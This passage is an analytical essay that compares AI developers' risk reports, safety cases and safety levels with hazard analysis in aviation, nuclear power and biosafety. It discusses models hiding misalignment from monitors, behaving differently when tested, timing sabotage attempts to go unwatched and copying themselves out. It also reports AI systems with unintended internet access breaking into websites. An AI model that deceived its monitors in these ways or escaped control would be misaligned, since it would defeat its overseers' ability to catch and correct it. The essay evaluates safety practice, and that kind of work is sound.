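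The scenario assumes that one of the monitoring models is too weak to deceive anyone. An STPA team could list that assumption as something to verify, but STPA has no procedure for verifying it.

The method takes little enough work that an AI company could try it with one or two people, starting with a single threat. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in an existing system. Fixing these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also suggests that AI could do part of the work, though an AI analyst might share the blind spots of the system it analyzes.

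### Safety cases that start too late

Safety cases have had more official support. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. Under an early proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, developers would argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, during a stated period of use.

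Researchers at the institute built on this proposal. One of their templates is for arguing that a model is safe because it cannot help with a serious cyberattack. That argument no longer holds once a model is capable enough to help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the strongest hacking abilities of any of the company's models so far, and acknowledges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The developer of a model like this has to argue that its safeguards work, which is harder.

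Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers write the safety case at the end. Developers train a model, look for dangerous behavior, and argue that the model is safe to release because they did not find enough to worry about. Aircraft engineers also test engines against bird strikes, but most of their safety case covers the decisions they made while designing the engine. An equivalent case for an AI model would cover what data the developer left out, how it trained the model, and which designs it rejected because they would be hard to monitor.

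Feakins and colleagues also find that the cyberattack template lacks an argument linking its evidence to its claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack. For example, if a model has failed a hundred hacking tests, someone still has to explain why it would also fail in a real attack.

Their alternative starts from the claim that the system will not lead to a catastrophe and breaks this down by two hazards. The model might help someone make a weapon, or it might only pretend to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the developer argues separately about development, release and later use. For weapons, the developer might first admit that it cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge from the training data. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further protection because that training is imperfect, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk.

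British safety law requires a risk to be reduced until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues turn to this rule because the harm from human extinction looks infinite, which makes the expected harm infinite even when the chance of extinction is tiny. The rule does not solve this problem, because no precaution costs too much if the harm is infinite. Somebody has to put a finite value on the harm or forbid the system.

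Their critique is strong evidence that AI developers have neglected known practice, but their own example also shows where that practice is insufficient. They discuss a report from OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training technique cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This large reduction was measured in tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Here too, the argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim is missing, and nobody yet has a good one.

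### Safety levels borrowed from biology

In 2023, Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Greater danger requires stronger protection, as it did with the P1 to P4 laboratories of 1976.

Anthropic changed the idea by grading a model on its abilities in tests instead of on a record of harm, much as the 1976 guidelines graded new bacteria by the source of their DNA.

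Containment also works differently for AI than for germs. A P4 laboratory keeps a germ away from the public, but Anthropic sells the public access to models at its third level. According to Anthropic's report of February 2026, the protections at that level include filters that screen conversations as they happen, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, vetting of customers who want an exemption, and security against theft of the model itself. Because millions of people use the models, the filters have to work under constant attack. The protections at the second level are less extensive and include training the model to avoid harmful answers and channels for reporting weaknesses.

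Feakins and colleagues compare these levels with the safety integrity levels used in other industries, which set a target for how often a protective system may fail. AI companies choose their own levels and base them on what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues would like shared industry standards for the hazards associated with each level, though they note that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels too.

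It can be hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. A steamboat inspector could read a gauge to check whether boiler pressure exceeded the limit of 110 pounds per square inch, but no instrument measures how far AI has automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

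Anthropic had also reworded two of its thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that the threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. thezvi expects any leading company to adjust a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and wants such changes to be much harder to make. The FDA's change plans for medical AI suggest a way to do this, by agreeing in advance on the evidence that would justify a change. By July 2026 the levels were less prominent, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put its notes on them in an appendix. The policy now relies heavily on regular risk reports.

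### A risk report in the form of a reactor study

The first trial of these reports was Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, who found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report of August 2026 is more ambitious. It covers models that the company uses only internally, and its section on misalignment has the outward form of a probabilistic risk assessment. For each kind of misalignment,

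expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Anthropic then adds up the kinds. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear in many situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in some.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
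| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Rasmussen's team filled its fault trees with data on how often valves and pumps fail. Anthropic has no comparable record of misaligned models causing catastrophes, so it expresses likelihoods in words, based on tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. In the February report, Anthropic gave priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by about half or more. That figure describes the size of the threat, not its likelihood.

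A nuclear assessor would first look for a common cause of failure, and would find one in Anthropic's claims. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deceive the people and programs that check them. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that nobody has caught a model doing something worse. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of those claims would fail if the first were false.

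Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a dangerous misalignment exists, and a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, and that both figures then rise to 1 in 2. The combined chance becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.013,

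or about 13 times as high. Anthropic allowed for this kind of error in a rough way. Its claims pointed to a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it was uncertain. An engineer would call that a safety reserve, although nobody can tell how large it is.

The assessor would also recognize the list of eight pathways to disaster, such as a model tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company, and would ask what was missing. In February, Anthropic had listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause. The August analysis leaves them out, which thezvi considers a serious omission. thezvi cites failures at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, where most of the harm was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. AECL similarly left programming errors out of its fault tree for the Therac-25.

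Another familiar argument concerns detection. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would usually have to try several times to do serious harm, so monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

Even if d is only 20 percent, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of detecting at least one. But a model that knows when nobody is watching could make all ten attempts at those times. thezvi also cites an embarrassing precedent from one of Anthropic's evaluations, in which AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. An STPA team would have asked how anyone would find out that the network was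 open.

Some of the reasoning would seem strange to an aviation or nuclear assessor. Anthropic estimates the total risk if every developer behaved as it does, and also the risk its own models add to the risk from everyone else's. A nuclear operator could not defend a weak reactor on the grounds that neighboring reactors were dangerous too. In February, Anthropic also concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, partly because staying in business lets it do useful things. Regulators also weigh benefits, but they do not let the company that profits make the decision.

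Outside review is still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written with access only to the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, cannot choose its regulator or veto the regulator's findings. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, but thezvi notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

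### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities has no close parallel in the older methods. A company can hide a fault from an inspector, as Volkswagen did, but a pipe cannot deliberately hide a crack. Because an AI model might conceal its aims, researchers have had to invent ways to look for them.

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. Anthropic used it to measure how often Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected its choices. As cheema describes, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and only a score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected this awareness to a particular choice.

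This can reveal something the model never wrote down, which ordinary testing cannot do. But it does not give researchers a list of the model's aims, and the scores depend on the judge, which was also an AI model. In its February report, Anthropic listed its interpretability work as "exploratory" and as only one of several kinds of evidence.

The company may not even have the tools to detect the hazard as it defines it. Under its definition, which thezvi quotes, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise objectionable. Such understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Without those tools, an inspector could not certify that the hazard is absent.

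Researchers also test their detection methods by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the usual tests expose it. This resembles the old practice of planting faults in a machine, and the Yakima hospital team did something similar when it disconnected the Therac-25's safety devices. But planted misbehavior may be cruder than misbehavior that arises naturally. Anthropic concludes from such experiments only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

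A clean test result is much stronger evidence that a model is safe if the tests catch most bad models. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If they catch nine in ten bad models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. If they catch only half, the chance is still about 2.6 percent. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly about how often the tests would catch a bad model. It thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but found the reasoning too weak in several places.

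A third source of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview considers how well the model can reason without writing its thoughts down and how well it can keep a secret. If it does both badly, people who read its reasoning have a good chance of noticing a plot. But developers can accidentally make this evidence unreliable. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model can learn to write reassuring reasoning without changing what it does. According to thezvi, the mistakes Anthropic disclosed in August included exposing its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure.

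Anthropic had Claude review the August risk assessment, and Claude raised the concern that Anthropic might be training its models to do well on the company's own safety measurements. That criticism is useful, but a favorable review from the system being assessed would be very weak evidence that the assessment was sound.

These techniques are new methods for an old purpose. Favarò and Saleh had already argued that operators need to see hazardous states before those states cause harm, and interpretability is meant to make one kind of hazardous state visible. It is therefore consistent with the weak reading of "no new safety principles". The strong reading is harder to defend, because a company that used every older method carefully would still have no way to check for hidden aims.

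### Between the two camps

In 2026, a systems safety engineer took a position between those of safety professionals and AI researchers. The engineer has designed safety cases, helped investigate failures and works on autonomous machines, and believes that advanced AI could threaten human existence. The engineer argued that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, and that some refuse to take AI risk seriously at all. The engineer agreed with AI researchers that the old frameworks do not transfer cleanly, but argued that some researchers discard everything high-hazard industries know about assurance.

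When the engineer's team wrote the operating limits for an autonomous system, it found that any value it left undefined could be abused in ways nobody intended. AI researchers have the same trouble with models that satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its purpose. Neither group can solve this problem by writing more rules, because no list covers every situation. Engineers instead restrict where a system operates, add layers of protection, and have independent people challenge the design.

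Mylius and Feakins both support the complaint about neglected knowledge, since the companies had no systematic hazard analysis in their frameworks and wrote their safety cases late. But the engineer goes too far in suggesting that the two fields differ mostly in vocabulary. An AI model may behave better when it is being tested, which a robot that finds a loophole in its operating limits does not usually do. The engineer accepts that safety cases will not solve alignment, but thinks it would be madness to rely on alignment without them.

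Some of what the engineer asks for does not depend on solving alignment. A company can decide today who has the authority to stop a release, what evidence that person needs, and what happens when a safety reviewer disagrees with a manager who wants to launch. In Mylius's hypothetical scenario, the security team noticed the theft in time but could not order a shutdown, and a better understanding of the model would not have helped.
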